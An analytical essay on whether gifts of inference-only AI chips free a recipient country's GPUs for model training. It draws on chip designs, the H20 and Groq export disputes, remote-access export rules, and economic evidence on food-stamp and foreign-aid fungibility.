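# Whether a gift of inference-only AI chips increases a country's AI training

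## Training, serving and chips that can only serve

An inference-only accelerator is a chip that runs trained AI models but cannot train new ones at a useful speed or cost. General-purpose accelerators, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres, can do both. People who work on possible AI treaties are interested in inference-only chips because one government could give them to another to share the use of AI without sharing the means to build more powerful systems. But the recipient may already own GPUs, and if the new chips take over the work of running models, it can use those GPUs for training.

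### What a chip does in each job

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it turns one text into another. Training is the computing that sets or changes those weights. Inference is the computing that uses the weights, without changing them, to produce outputs. Running inference for users is called serving. The model processes and produces text as tokens, which are fragments about the length of a short word.

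Training and serving both begin with a forward pass. The chip turns the tokens into numbers and multiplies them by one matrix of weights after another, until the last layer yields a probability for each possible next token. The chip does one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, so a model with P parameters needs about 2P operations per token. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion.

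Inference stops there, but in training the chip goes on to compare the prediction with the actual next token and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. A backward pass then runs from the last layer to the first and calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives how much computation this takes. For a layer that computes Y = XW, where X is the incoming data and W the weights, the backward pass needs two more multiplications of the same size. Xᵀ(∂L/∂Y) gives the effect of the weights on the loss L, and (∂L/∂Y)Wᵀ gives the effect of the incoming data, which the preceding layer needs for its calculation. That adds 4P operations per token to the 2P of the forward pass. EleutherAI, a research group, accordingly puts the computation for a whole training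 run at C = 6PD, where D is the number of tokens in the training data. After each batch of text, the chip moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch.

Memory is a bigger obstacle to training than the factor of three in arithmetic, which would not by itself prevent a chip from being used for training. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, so the chips must either store or recompute them. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that storing all of them would take roughly 84 terabytes for a 64-layer model and a batch of 4 million tokens. Developers therefore store some and recompute the rest.

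Training also produces heavy traffic between chips. A large run splits each batch across thousands of chips, which must combine their results before every update so that they all keep the same weights. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives a speed of about 400 gigabytes per second for the cables between server racks, and suggests that racks that only output text could manage with 100 kilobytes per second, four million times less. Scher and Thiergart (2024) base a proposal on this gap in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They would allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only very slow ones to the outside, so that the group could serve text but would be of little use to a large training run.

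Inference has two phases. During prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, which the chip company MatX points out is much like training. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the model's weights. To avoid repeating work on earlier text, the chip stores some results for every token in a cache, which for a mid-sized model can reach 8 gigabytes at a context of 8,000 tokens. Decode fetches a lot of data for very little arithmetic, so memory speed is usually the bottleneck. A chip designed only for decode can use its silicon for fast memory and leave out much of what training requires.

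GPUs can do all of this because every step consists of multiplying and adding, and because software decides which operations run and in what order. According to Scher and Thiergart, this shared arithmetic also makes it hard for an inspector to tell training from serving at the level of the chip. Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described GPUs as the main platform for both. It explained that specialised chips run faster on the task they were built for, but suit fewer tasks and are harder to change afterwards. The two jobs also overlap, since some training methods, including reinforcement learning, have the model generate large amounts of text.

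### Three sorts of inference chip

Companies use the words "inference chip" for products that differ a great deal in how firmly they rule out training.

Some chips sold for inference are programmable and can also train models. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, lists its Inferentia2 as an inference accelerator, but AWS's *Neuron Glossary* describes the chip as supporting both training and inference. It also gives Inferentia2 the same computing core as Trainium1, the company's first training chip, and lists only the original Inferentia as inference-only. According to Hwang, earlier generations of Google's own AI chips concentrated on inference and a later one did both. A chip's label is therefore poor evidence of whether it can train. A donor who sent Inferentia2 chips believing they could only serve models would be directly giving the recipient training capacity.

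Other chips have designs that make training difficult. The best current candidate is Groq 3 LPX, which NVIDIA (2026) put into full production in August. Each chip has 500 megabytes of very fast memory, and a compiler fixes in advance when every operation runs and when every piece of data moves. A rack joins 256 chips, for a total of 128 gigabytes of fast memory. That is far less than the 84 terabytes in the textbook's training example, although the rack can also use several terabytes of slower memory. NVIDIA sells LPX for fast token generation, and in a benchmark on Gemma 4 31B, an open model, the system generated 3,400 tokens per second. Training on it may still be possible. The obstacles are engineering problems, and how much they would hinder a state depends on how much effort it put into solving them.

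In the arrangement NVIDIA describes, LPX chips work alongside GPUs rather than replacing them. The GPUs process the prompt and handle attention, the part of the model that draws on earlier text, while the LPX chips compute the feed-forward layers, which usually contain most of the weights. A country that received LPX racks and ran them this way would still have to use GPUs for every answer.

The most restricted chips are built to run a single model. Taalas, a Toronto company that AMD agreed to buy in August (AMD, 2026), makes a chip called HC1 with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the company's own account, co-founder Bajic reports 17,000 tokens per second for each user, nearly ten times the speed of the best alternative at a tenth of the power. The owner can change how much text the model takes in and can attach low-rank adapters, small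 sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour. The adapters are stored in ordinary on-chip memory, as *Taalas HC1* in the newsletter Kaitchup explains, while the base model stays fixed. It is hard to see how any software could make such a chip train a different model.

The design also has drawbacks for the buyer. Taalas compressed the model's weights to 3 and 6 bits each to fit it on the chip, and Bajic concedes that this caused some loss of quality. He also says that Llama 3.1 8B is clearly not at the leading edge. Moving to a newer model requires new chips, which take about two months to make from the day Taalas receives the model. Taalas planned a chip for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available, for this winter. Being limited to one model has some appeal for a donor, because whoever orders the chips chooses the model.

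### Could the restriction hold?

Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked whether inference chips could be credible evidence that a country was not conducting large training runs. They concluded that the chips of 2024 mostly could not. They judged that some could be repurposed for training without much effort, and cited a blog post whose author did so with Inferentia. Others may be unsuitable for training because they carry out operations in a fixed order and lack the ones that a backward pass needs. Even then, a capable state might run the missing operations on other chips or approximate them.

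Manufacturers try to make chips that are good at inference, and have had little commercial reason to make them bad at anything else. A credible restriction would need new chips deliberately designed to be bad at training. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing and testing them would take two years or more, followed by mass production. They acknowledge that the task may be effectively impossible, since researchers could invent training methods suited to those chips. They are more hopeful about domestic rules, where the developer is a company with fewer resources and possible whistleblowers.

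HC1 came later, and it addresses that worry better than a programmable chip can, because fixed weights are a stronger barrier to training than an awkward order of operations. But the case for studying gifts of such chips doesn't depend on whether the restriction works. If it fails, the recipient can train on the donated chips, but the more interesting possibility is that the recipient gains training capacity even when the restriction holds perfectly.

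### Why a state might offer them

If an agreement to limit AI development required members to switch off all their AI chips, compliance would be simple to check, but Scher and Thiergart note that this could disrupt critical services and a good deal of economic activity. Proposals therefore tend to allow some uses of chips and ban others. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for example, considers an agreement that allows chips to run existing models but bans large-scale training. Inference-only chips would build that restriction into the hardware. Scher and Thiergart call them "an excellent opportunity to get value out of AI inference without imposing risks", provided that the risks come from training and not from inference.

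Permitting inference-only chips leads easily to the idea of giving them away. A government with few chips of its own has little to gain from promising not to train large models, and might want something in return. Serving capacity is an attractive offer because the recipient's hospitals, schools and offices get working AI while the donor keeps the machines that make new models. Scher and Thiergart do not propose such gifts, since they leave the sharing of benefits outside their study. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their work likewise concentrates on where chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do.

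A draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It makes a comparable distinction between AI chips and the equipment used to manufacture them. It presumes approval for sales of chips within member states, but not for sales of the equipment. This is partly because chips have a short working life, so a sale affects a country's capacity only briefly.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* treats inference as a possible danger in its own right, because a sufficiently capable model can do forbidden research for whoever runs it, and running a model takes relatively few chips. The paper therefore considers screening prompts and outputs. A bargain built on inference chips is safest when the donor would not mind the recipient using the models on them for anything, which is an argument for model-specific chips.

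### Measuring a gift

Comparing donated chips with the ones a country already has requires a common unit. The usual choice is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. In its *AI Chip Sales* database, the research group Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversions for Amazon's chips in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) imply that about six of the older Inferentia or Trainium1 chips equal one H100. NVIDIA rates an LPX rack at 315 quadrillion operations per second, against about 2 quadrillion for an H100, so one rack counts as roughly 160 H100-equivalents.

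The unit suits training better than serving because it counts arithmetic, whereas decode depends largely on memory. Epoch AI now has a separate index for inference that includes memory and the links between chips. Its *AI chips* page reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. An LPX rack may well serve more users than 160 H100s would. The rating means even less for HC1, because that chip runs only one model. The relevant figure for HC1 is the number of H100s needed to serve the same model to the same people.

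Suppose a ministry owns 1,000 H100s and uses all of them to run a public chatbot. Under an AI agreement, a foreign government donates enough inference-only chips to run the whole chatbot. The ministry can't train anything on the new chips, but it can move the chatbot to them, which frees its 1,000 H100s for training. Running at 40% of their rated speed, the H100s could train a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in about a week. Before the gift, the ministry could have done that on its own chips only by taking the chatbot offline.

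## The argument that a gift of inference chips increases training

The ministry in that example gains training capacity because a job moves from one set of chips to another. The extra training is the substitution effect, and the GPUs that no longer have to serve are the released capacity. Leicht, in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, describes the same mechanism for chips that Nvidia sells to China. They could take over serving from smuggled training chips, which would then be free to train. For a gift, the argument has five premises:

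1. The recipient has general-purpose accelerators that now serve models.
2. The gifted chips can do that work.
3. The released accelerators can train models.
4. The recipient wants to do more training than it can do now.
5. Nothing stops it from moving the accelerators to training.

If all five premises hold, the recipient does more training with the gift than it would have without it, but the argument doesn't show how much more. Each premise is usually true of some of a country's chips and false of others, so a good objection is more likely to shrink the effect than to remove it.

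### Objections to the premises

Many countries that would welcome donated chips own few GPUs or none. Their hospitals and schools may buy AI services from foreign companies, or go without. A gift to such a country frees no GPUs for training, because none were running inference. But a gift can also free GPUs that a country plans to buy. A government that is about to buy 500 GPUs for a national chatbot can accept the gift, buy the GPUs anyway and train on all of them. The objection succeeds where a country has no GPUs and no prospect of getting them, and a donor worried about training has a good reason to start with such countries.

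The GPUs may also belong to someone other than the recipient. If a health ministry receives the chips and a private cloud company owns the GPUs, the ministry has no inference work on those GPUs to move to the new chips. But people who use the ministry's free service may stop paying for the company's, leaving the company with idle GPUs that it can use for training or rent out. This substitution is slower than moving work directly, and it can happen without anyone in government intending it.

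Whether the gifted chips can take over existing inference work depends on their design. Taalas's HC1 runs only Llama 3.1 8B, so a ministry whose chatbot uses a larger model can't move it to the HC1 without changing models. Nvidia's LPX racks work alongside GPUs, so some GPUs would have to keep serving models. Any new chip also needs its own software, and engineers may prefer to leave a working service alone.

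These limits seldom eliminate the effect. The ministry could send routine questions to the small model and keep a few GPUs for hard ones. An LPX rack takes over part of the calculation behind each answer, so the same number of answers should need less GPU time. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND argued on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast from August 2025, that moving software to another company's chips is a one-time cost. He pointed out that Google paid it when it switched to its own chips and that OpenAI was paying it to use Amazon's. The donor also has a reason to choose chips that can replace GPUs for at least some services people already use, because chips that can't are a less attractive gift.

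The premise that the released accelerators can be used for training is more open to doubt. Owners have reason to train on their best chips and run inference on the rest, so a gift might release only the country's worst hardware. Somala's *Ban the H20*, a guest post for the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives some reason to think that China's chips are divided roughly this way. He estimates that a GPU one generation old might deliver 60–70% of the inference performance of a current one, although it quickly becomes obsolete for training. He also cites an Alibaba Cloud researcher's observation that many of the "10,000-GPU clusters" Chinese firms have claimed are collections of disconnected GPUs, spread over different sites or models. Such chips can run inference, but they are poorly suited to training a frontier model.

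However, the owner decides which chips to move from serving to training, and it will pick the ones that train best. Suppose the ministry serves its chatbot on 700 old GPUs and 300 new ones because the old ones can't meet demand alone. If each old GPU serves 60–70% as much as a new one, the new ones do about 40% of the work. A gift that covers that 40% lets the ministry move all 300 new GPUs to training and keep the old ones serving. The objection holds in full only if every good chip is already training. Even then, the old chips may be useful for smaller jobs that don't need thousands of connected GPUs, such as adapting an existing model or running experiments.

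Some potential recipients have said they have enough training capacity. In May 2025 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had enough high-end chips to keep training "for a few more generations", according to Nikkei Asia's *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for "generations"*. Li (2025) reported in *Tencent Says It Has Enough AI Chip Stockpile for Models* that Lau said again in August that Tencent had enough chips to train and upgrade its models. Such a company might use GPUs freed by the gift to serve more customers.

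Lau was speaking to analysts who were worried about the chip supply, so he had reason to sound relaxed. Sun, in *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage*, reports that by November he was telling them that Tencent put its own needs ahead of renting chips out when chips were scarce, and that its cloud revenue would otherwise have grown faster. Those remarks suggest that released GPUs at Tencent would go first to cloud customers, some of whom might train on them. They also show a large company moving chips between uses as supply changes, as the argument assumes a recipient can. Justin Lin, then a leading researcher at Alibaba, described a tighter position when he told a summit in Beijing that his team was stretched thin and that meeting delivery demands took up most of its resources. So two companies in the same country might respond to the same gift quite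 differently.

The gift should move some GPUs to training even if the recipient wants more serving more than it wants more training. Before the gift, the ministry had already divided its GPUs between the two jobs, or had at least considered doing so. Once the donated chips meet the most pressing demand for answers, an extra hour of serving is worth less to the ministry than it was, while an extra hour of training is worth as much as before. The exception is a recipient whose schools and hospitals would use so much more AI than they can get that the gift barely reduces the shortage. That recipient may put the gifted chips to new uses and leave every GPU where it is.

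Finally, a shortage of electricity or a legal limit might prevent the recipient from moving its GPUs to training. A data centre with no spare electricity can't run the new chips alongside busy GPUs, although a chip as power-efficient as HC1 would need little. A legal limit is more promising: an AI agreement could cap the computing that each member devotes to training, and the recipient would then have to leave its freed GPUs idle or use them for something else. The cap would have to cover the GPUs that the recipient already owned. Requiring the recipient to use the donated chips only for serving wouldn't prevent the move, because it could fully comply while training on its old GPUs.

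### Misuse, smuggling and money

The substitution effect is easy to confuse with other ways a gift could affect training, and a measure that addresses one may do nothing about another.

The recipient might misuse the gifted chips by training on them. *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, gives a possible example. The H20 is a GPU that Nvidia designed for China, and it suits inference much better than training. Tencent's own reports suggest that it may nonetheless have used H20s to train its model Hunyuan-Large. A donor worried about such misuse might insist on chips with fixed weights, which would prevent it. They would not prevent the substitution effect, because there the extra training happens on other chips.

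Smuggling and resale move chips to places the supplier didn't intend. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is a gap in the trade statistics. The value of the servers that China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping there. They attribute the gap to goods that pass through other countries, and think that a meaningful share of those goods are AI chips. Inspectors who check where chips are could catch this, but they would find nothing wrong at the ministry, where every donated chip and every GPU is still in its proper rack. Smuggling does affect how much a gift could increase training, because the GPUs it could free for training include smuggled ones that now serve models.

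A gift also saves money. If the ministry had budgeted $10 million for serving, it could spend that money on GPUs for training instead, provided it can buy GPUs freely. In an open market, a government can have as much training capacity as it is willing to pay for, and a gift that saves it $10 million is worth about the same as $10 million in cash. Keeping its old GPUs on serving would then do little to limit training, because it could buy others to train on.

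Where export controls or shortages ration GPUs, the $10 million may buy very few. IFP quotes the chief executive of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who said "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported in November that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips cost as much as $2.8 million on the black market, while Nvidia was restricting how much its cloud partners could rent to Chinese customers. Savings still buy something at those prices, so rationing reduces the training a state gains by spending them on GPUs but doesn't eliminate it. Rationing makes substitution more valuable, because a state gains more from freeing its GPUs when it can't replace them. A treaty that restricts sales of GPUs and encourages gifts of inference chips would create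 these conditions.

The gift might instead lead the ministry to cancel planned GPU purchases. Suppose it was going to buy 500 GPUs next year to keep up with demand for the chatbot, and the donated chips make them unnecessary. If it cancels the order, the country ends up with fewer GPUs than it would have had, and training need not increase. If it buys the GPUs anyway and uses them for training, that is substitution with future GPUs rather than existing ones. The ministry could also cancel the order and move the 1,000 GPUs it already has to training. A donor who watched only the import figures would then wrongly conclude that training had not increased.

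### Access over the internet

Now suppose that the foreign government gives the ministry free use of a model in the donor's data centres instead of sending chips. The chatbot sends each question to that model over the internet. This frees the ministry's 1,000 H100s for training, just as a shipment of inference-only chips would. All five premises still apply if access to the model replaces the hardware.

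So any supply of inference creates this problem, even one that doesn't come from outside. Tom's Hardware's *China's Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs* reports Lau's remark that doubling the efficiency of inference would effectively double the number of GPUs. A company that needs half as many chips to give the same answers can train on the other half. Anyone who objects to gifts of inference chips solely because of the substitution effect should be equally worried by a generous subscription to a foreign AI service, or by an open model that needs unusually little compute to run.

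Remote access does give the donor more control, because the donor can end the service at any time. The ministry must then return its H100s to the chatbot or let the chatbot fail. Heim argued on the podcast that the United States should rent computing power to China instead of selling it chips, partly because renting preserves this kind of leverage. Under his proposal, however, customers may be able to train directly on the chips they rent. A donor that supplies only answers from a fixed model avoids that risk, but not the substitution effect.

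Leicht likes the rental idea but doubts that it would satisfy China, since no government wants its economy to rely on data centres abroad that somebody else can switch off. A cautious recipient would keep enough GPUs to take over inference again if the service stopped. Keeping this reserve needn't reduce training by much, because a training run can stop and later resume from a saved copy of the model. The ministry could train on the reserve GPUs until it needed them for inference.

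US policy now treats remote computing and shipped chips as closely related. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, introduced a rule in November to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip exports. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold, for a single data centre or a linked group, is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in US export rules. This is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The rule also covers chips that their owner starts using for this purpose only after the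 original export.

The rule's stated purpose is to control what foreign companies do with chips they reach remotely. BIS does not mention the chips those companies have at home, but the rule may affect those too. According to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the news site AIAIAI.FYI's summary of that research firm's work, Chinese labs may respond by training at home and running inference overseas. That would be the substitution effect on a large scale. The forecast was made two weeks after the rule took effect, but it is plausible because a limit based on size restricts training more than serving, which companies can divide among small, separate sites.

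### The dispute over the H20

The H20 was the subject of the longest public argument so far about supplying inference capacity to a rival. Nvidia designed it to stay just within limits that the United States set in 2023, which covered computing power but not memory speed. Heim explained that the H20 has about a seventh of the H100's computing power but faster memory, at 4 terabytes per second. Somala calculates that it can produce 20% more tokens per second than an H100. The Trump administration stopped sales in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. The H20 is an imperfect parallel to a donated inference-only chip, because Nvidia was selling it and buyers could train on it, though slowly.

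Heim wanted the ban to stay, mainly because Nvidia might sell China a million H20s, while Huawei was expected to make about 200,000 AI chips in 2025. He also thought that inference had become more valuable, because models now use a lot of it to reason at length before they answer, and developers train new models on text that existing models generate. His case therefore rests on the value of inference itself, including its use in training. He came closest to the release argument when he said that AI chips increase China's total capacity for deployment and training in the meantime, but he did not say that H20s would free other chips.

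Somala's case for a ban also depends on what inference can do. He argues that reasoning models, AI agents and automated research all make inference a source of new capabilities, so a country with more of it will innovate faster. He mentions freeing chips for training only once, in passing, when he writes that open models running on China's scattered older GPUs let companies "preserve limited high-quality compute for model development". This is a small example of the substitution effect, but the chips that take over the serving are ones China already had, and he doesn't extend the point to the H20.

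IFP opposed a pending order of 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. It argued that inference chips produce training data and support reinforcement learning, and that Chinese companies would probably also build the H20s into supercomputers that broke existing export rules. AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* also relies on the growing importance of inference, especially for reasoning models.

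Leicht makes the best case he can for allowing the sales, though he isn't sure he accepts it. Earlier American controls, he argues, aimed at China's ability to build frontier models, and China had adapted to that. Its economic plans depended on using AI widely, which takes a lot of inference. A ban on inference chips would look like an attack on Chinese growth, and might provoke sabotage, a state-run AI programme or a move against Taiwan. Sales would also keep Chinese companies on Nvidia's products for longer and delay the development of a Chinese alternative. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* makes the related point that restrictions push China to develop its own chips. Neither argument depends on whether the H20 frees up computing capacity for training.

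But Leicht does consider the release argument as a possible reason for a ban. He says its broadest form is a "total compute" policy, which would keep China's total computing power below some threshold. He objects that the American government regards computing power as the foundation of the future economy, and that China plans to use a great deal of it throughout its own. Beijing would therefore see a cap as a limit on its growth, however narrowly Washington described it.

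Leicht objects to the policy, but he never denies that smuggled GPUs would return to training once H20s took over their inference work. His objection is also weaker against a limit on training alone, because a country under such a limit could run as much inference as it liked.

He relies on the same reasoning himself. His main worry about the sales is that each H20 frees one comparable Huawei chip for export, which would help China compete with American suppliers abroad. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* also warns that selling Nvidia chips to Chinese labs frees Huawei's scarce computing power for export. If an imported chip can free a Huawei chip for export, it can also free one for training at home, provided the Huawei chip is good enough to train on. Heim had doubts about that, citing overheating and immature software.

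The dispute became less relevant after Chinese officials blocked purchases of the H20 in 2025 and President Trump later approved sales of the H200. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes the H200 as far more powerful than any other AI chip that American firms sell to China. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Beijing had agreed to let the H200 in, although the American licence Nvidia had disclosed was for small amounts and specific customers. The more strong training chips a country can import, the less it gains from freeing its existing ones from inference work, but freeing them would still matter if imports were small.

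### The dispute over Groq's chips

In the same month, Reuters reported that Nvidia was preparing a version of its Groq chips for sale in China and expected to have them ready in May. Nvidia had licensed the technology from the start-up Groq late in 2025, and it uses the chips, which it calls language processing units (LPUs), in the LPX racks. One of Reuters' two sources said that the chips to be sold in China were neither downgraded nor made specifically for that market, but could be adapted to work with other systems. That would be necessary because Nvidia pairs LPUs with its Vera Rubin GPUs, which it can't sell there. Two days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the story "totally false", according to an update to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq inferencing* (2026).

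In August, the technology news site The Information cited two Nvidia employees who said that small shipments of LPUs to China would begin by the end of 2026 and that several Chinese customers had already placed orders. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*, the employees said the chips were unchanged because they already complied with American export rules. Nvidia had rewritten the software that divides work between LPUs and GPUs so that LPUs could run alongside processors available in China. It was unclear whether Beijing would allow the orders.

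Nvidia also called that report incorrect. Reuters' *Nvidia Denies Report it is Rolling Out China AI Chip By Year-End* (2026) quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying that the company had no LPU sales in China "today" and no "China-specific" LPU on its roadmap. Tom's Hardware noted that this denial was narrower than Huang's. It does not rule out a later sale of the ordinary chip, which sources inside or close to the company had described in both reports. The public record shows no confirmed sale.

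None of this coverage discusses what Chinese companies would do with the GPUs that LPUs replaced. Reuters covers the subject as a matter of market share and export rules. LPUs would fit the argument about gifts better than H20s do. An H20 can train, so a country that imports a million of them gains some training capacity directly. LPUs are so poorly suited to training that most of any increase would have to come from GPUs freed from inference, or from using LPUs for the inference that training requires.

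The increase might still be small. Because LPUs run alongside GPUs, a Chinese buyer would have to assign some of its scarce GPUs to work with them. Baidu and several other Chinese companies already make inference chips, so the LPUs might replace those chips instead of GPUs. A shipment of LPUs would speed up answers for a company that already does all its serving on Baidu's chips, but it would not free any GPUs for training.

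## What food stamps, foreign aid and uranium show about restricted gifts

No direct record exists of what a state does with its other GPUs after it receives inference-only chips, but governments have long made other kinds of restricted gifts. They hand out vouchers that buy only food, lend money for a specific sector, and supply nuclear fuel only for civilian reactors. Recipients were often already paying for the same thing, and economists and arms-control analysts have tried to work out what they do with the resources the gift frees up.

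### When a voucher is worth the same as cash

Economists usually trace the standard analysis of restricted gifts to Herman Southworth's 1945 article on food subsidies. A household that spends $300 a month on food might start receiving $200 a month in vouchers that it can spend only on food. It can then buy the same food with the vouchers and $100 of its own money, which leaves it $200 more each month to spend on anything.

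How much more food the household buys depends on how it spends extra money in general. If it spends ten cents of each additional dollar on food, its food spending rises by $20, to $320, and it has $180 more for rent, clothes or savings. A $200 cheque would have had the same effect. Economists call such a gift inframarginal, meaning that the recipient would have bought at least that much of the good if given cash instead.

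The restriction changes what the household buys only when the vouchers are worth more than about $333. With a cheque for $400, the household would spend $340 on food. With $400 in vouchers that it can't sell, it buys $400 of food, because the vouchers can't buy anything else. The threshold is slightly higher than the $300 the household originally spent on food because the gift makes the household richer, and a richer household buys a little more food.

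Hastings and Shapiro (2018), in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?*, prove the result in a footnote. A household with cash income y and vouchers b that spends f on food has y − max(0, f − b) left for everything else. When f is greater than b, this equals y + b − f, which is what the household would have left if b had arrived as cash. So if a household with vouchers chooses to spend more than b on food, and its preferences meet some ordinary conditions, it would make the same choice with cash.

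The same condition applies to the ministry with the chatbot. If the donated chips can do less work than its GPUs now do in serving, the ministry can use all of them to free GPUs for training. The gift is then worth as much to the ministry as a gift of the GPUs it frees. If the chips can do more than the existing serving work, only the excess has to go to new serving.

### Households that don't treat vouchers as cash

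The theory assumes that people treat all their money as interchangeable. Hastings and Shapiro tested this on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American successor to food stamps. SNAP is a good test because most recipients meet the inframarginal condition, which means they spend at least as much on food at home as they get in benefits. Hastings and Shapiro cite an estimate that 84% of recipient households do so.

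They obtained the purchase records of nearly half a million regular customers of a large grocery chain, from 2006 to 2012, and picked out 24,456 households that started using SNAP during that time. After joining, the average household received about $200 a month in benefits and raised its monthly spending on eligible food by about $110, or between 50 and 60 cents for each dollar of benefits. Its spending on other goods at the chain rose by only about $5.

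Households often join SNAP after another change, such as losing a job, that might itself affect what they eat. Hastings and Shapiro therefore compared their result with what happened during two other kinds of change in benefits. Many households leave the programme after a multiple of six months, when they have to prove again that they qualify, and food spending fell at those points by a little over half as much as benefits did. When Congress raised benefits in 2008 and 2009, recipients spent about 53 cents of each additional dollar on food.

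To measure the effect of cash, Hastings and Shapiro used the large swings in petrol prices over the same years. When petrol became expensive in 2007, the households that bought the most of it needed almost $100 a month more to pay for it, yet they hardly cut their spending on food. The estimates imply that a household spends at most ten cents of an extra dollar of cash on food. The gap between vouchers and cash remained when they looked only at households whose benefits were smaller than their usual food bill, for whom the theory predicts no gap.

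The data come from one chain, so part of the increase could be spending that households moved from other stores. But to explain the whole difference between vouchers and cash, households would have had to move about 15 percentage points of their grocery spending to the chain when they joined SNAP. National data suggest they moved about one point.

Hastings and Shapiro explain the gap by mental accounting, the habit of earmarking money for different purposes depending on where it came from. People they interviewed at a food pantry often said they would spend extra benefits differently from extra cash. SNAP households also made less effort to save money, buying fewer store-brand goods and using fewer coupons, but only on products the benefits covered.

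Earlier studies fit the theory better. Hoynes and Schanzenbach studied the original introduction of food stamps and estimated that households spent 16 to 32 cents of each dollar of stamps on food, compared with 9 or 10 cents of each dollar of cash. Their margins of error were too wide to rule out that the two were equal. Hastings and Shapiro's result deserves more weight because their sample is much larger and their margins of error are far narrower.

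By that estimate, the $300 household in the example would spend about $410 on food after the gift, much more than the $320 that the textbook model predicts. The vouchers would still free about $90 of the household's money for other things, or nearly half the gift.

Governments may have mental accounts too. Grants tend to stay in the budget where they arrive, which economists call the flypaper effect. A ministry of health that receives chips for a chatbot may think of its existing GPUs as belonging to the health service, and a ministry of science that wants to train a model may have no claim on them. But officials who manage scarce GPUs usually know what each one is used for and what else it could be used for, and they have more at stake than a shopper deciding whether to use a coupon. Mental accounting would probably slow or reduce the shift of GPUs to training, but it is a weak safeguard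 against a government that has made training a priority.

### What governments do with earmarked aid

Foreign aid is a closer comparison because the recipient is a state and the donor often has the same worry, that help for a harmless purpose will pay for a harmful one. Aid is fungible to the extent that the recipient can respond by moving its own money elsewhere.

Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu (1998), in *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid*, studied 14 developing countries between 1971 and 1990. They compared how much spending on a sector rose with a cheap loan for that sector and with an extra dollar of general government revenue. If a dollar lent for farming raises farm spending by a full dollar, the loan isn't fungible at all. If it raises farm spending by no more than a dollar of general revenue would, the government has treated the loan as money it could spend on anything.

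The effect varied a lot by sector. A dollar lent for agriculture had no measurable effect on agricultural spending, while a dollar lent for energy raised energy spending by about 36 cents. A dollar lent for transport and communication raised spending in that sector by 92 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from the full dollar. The results for education depended on which set of spending figures was used, and those for health were too imprecise to support any conclusion.

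They are unsure why transport was different but suggest two reasons. Donors to that sector often required the government to put in a share of its own money. Transport projects are also large and hard to divide, so a government can't easily cut its own spending by the exact amount of the loan. If the loan pays for a port that the government was never going to build, it has no port budget to spend elsewhere. The equivalent for chips would be a gift that lets the recipient run a service it would not otherwise have run, such as a chatbot in a country that has none.

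In principle, a donor can prevent the diversion by finding out what the recipient was already spending and requiring it to keep spending that much. Feyzioglu and colleagues think this is very hard in practice. Government revenue in poor countries changes so much from year to year that last year's budget is a poor guide to what this year's would have been without the aid. Several donors may fund the same purpose without coordinating, and some aid never passes through the budget. A donor of chips would have a similar problem estimating how many GPUs the recipient would have kept using for inference without the gift, especially while demand for AI is growing quickly.

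Missing budget records can also make aid look more fungible than it is. Suppose a donor pays foreign experts to train teachers and the government never enters this in its accounts. Recorded spending on education stays the same, and a researcher who expected it to rise by the value of the aid will conclude that the government withdrew its own money. Van de Sijpe's *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* separates aid that appears in the budget from aid that doesn't, and shows that earlier studies got biased results by mixing them. Van de Sijpe finds that technical cooperation, which made up most of the aid to health and education, displaced little of the recipients' own spending.

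### Does aid pay for armies?

Governments probably spend most of the money that aid frees up in one civilian sector on other civilian purposes. Donors worry more about military spending. Feyzioglu and colleagues found no sign that loans raised defence spending, although their estimates were rough. For transport loans, the central estimate was that defence spending rose by 36 cents per dollar lent, but the margin of error included zero.

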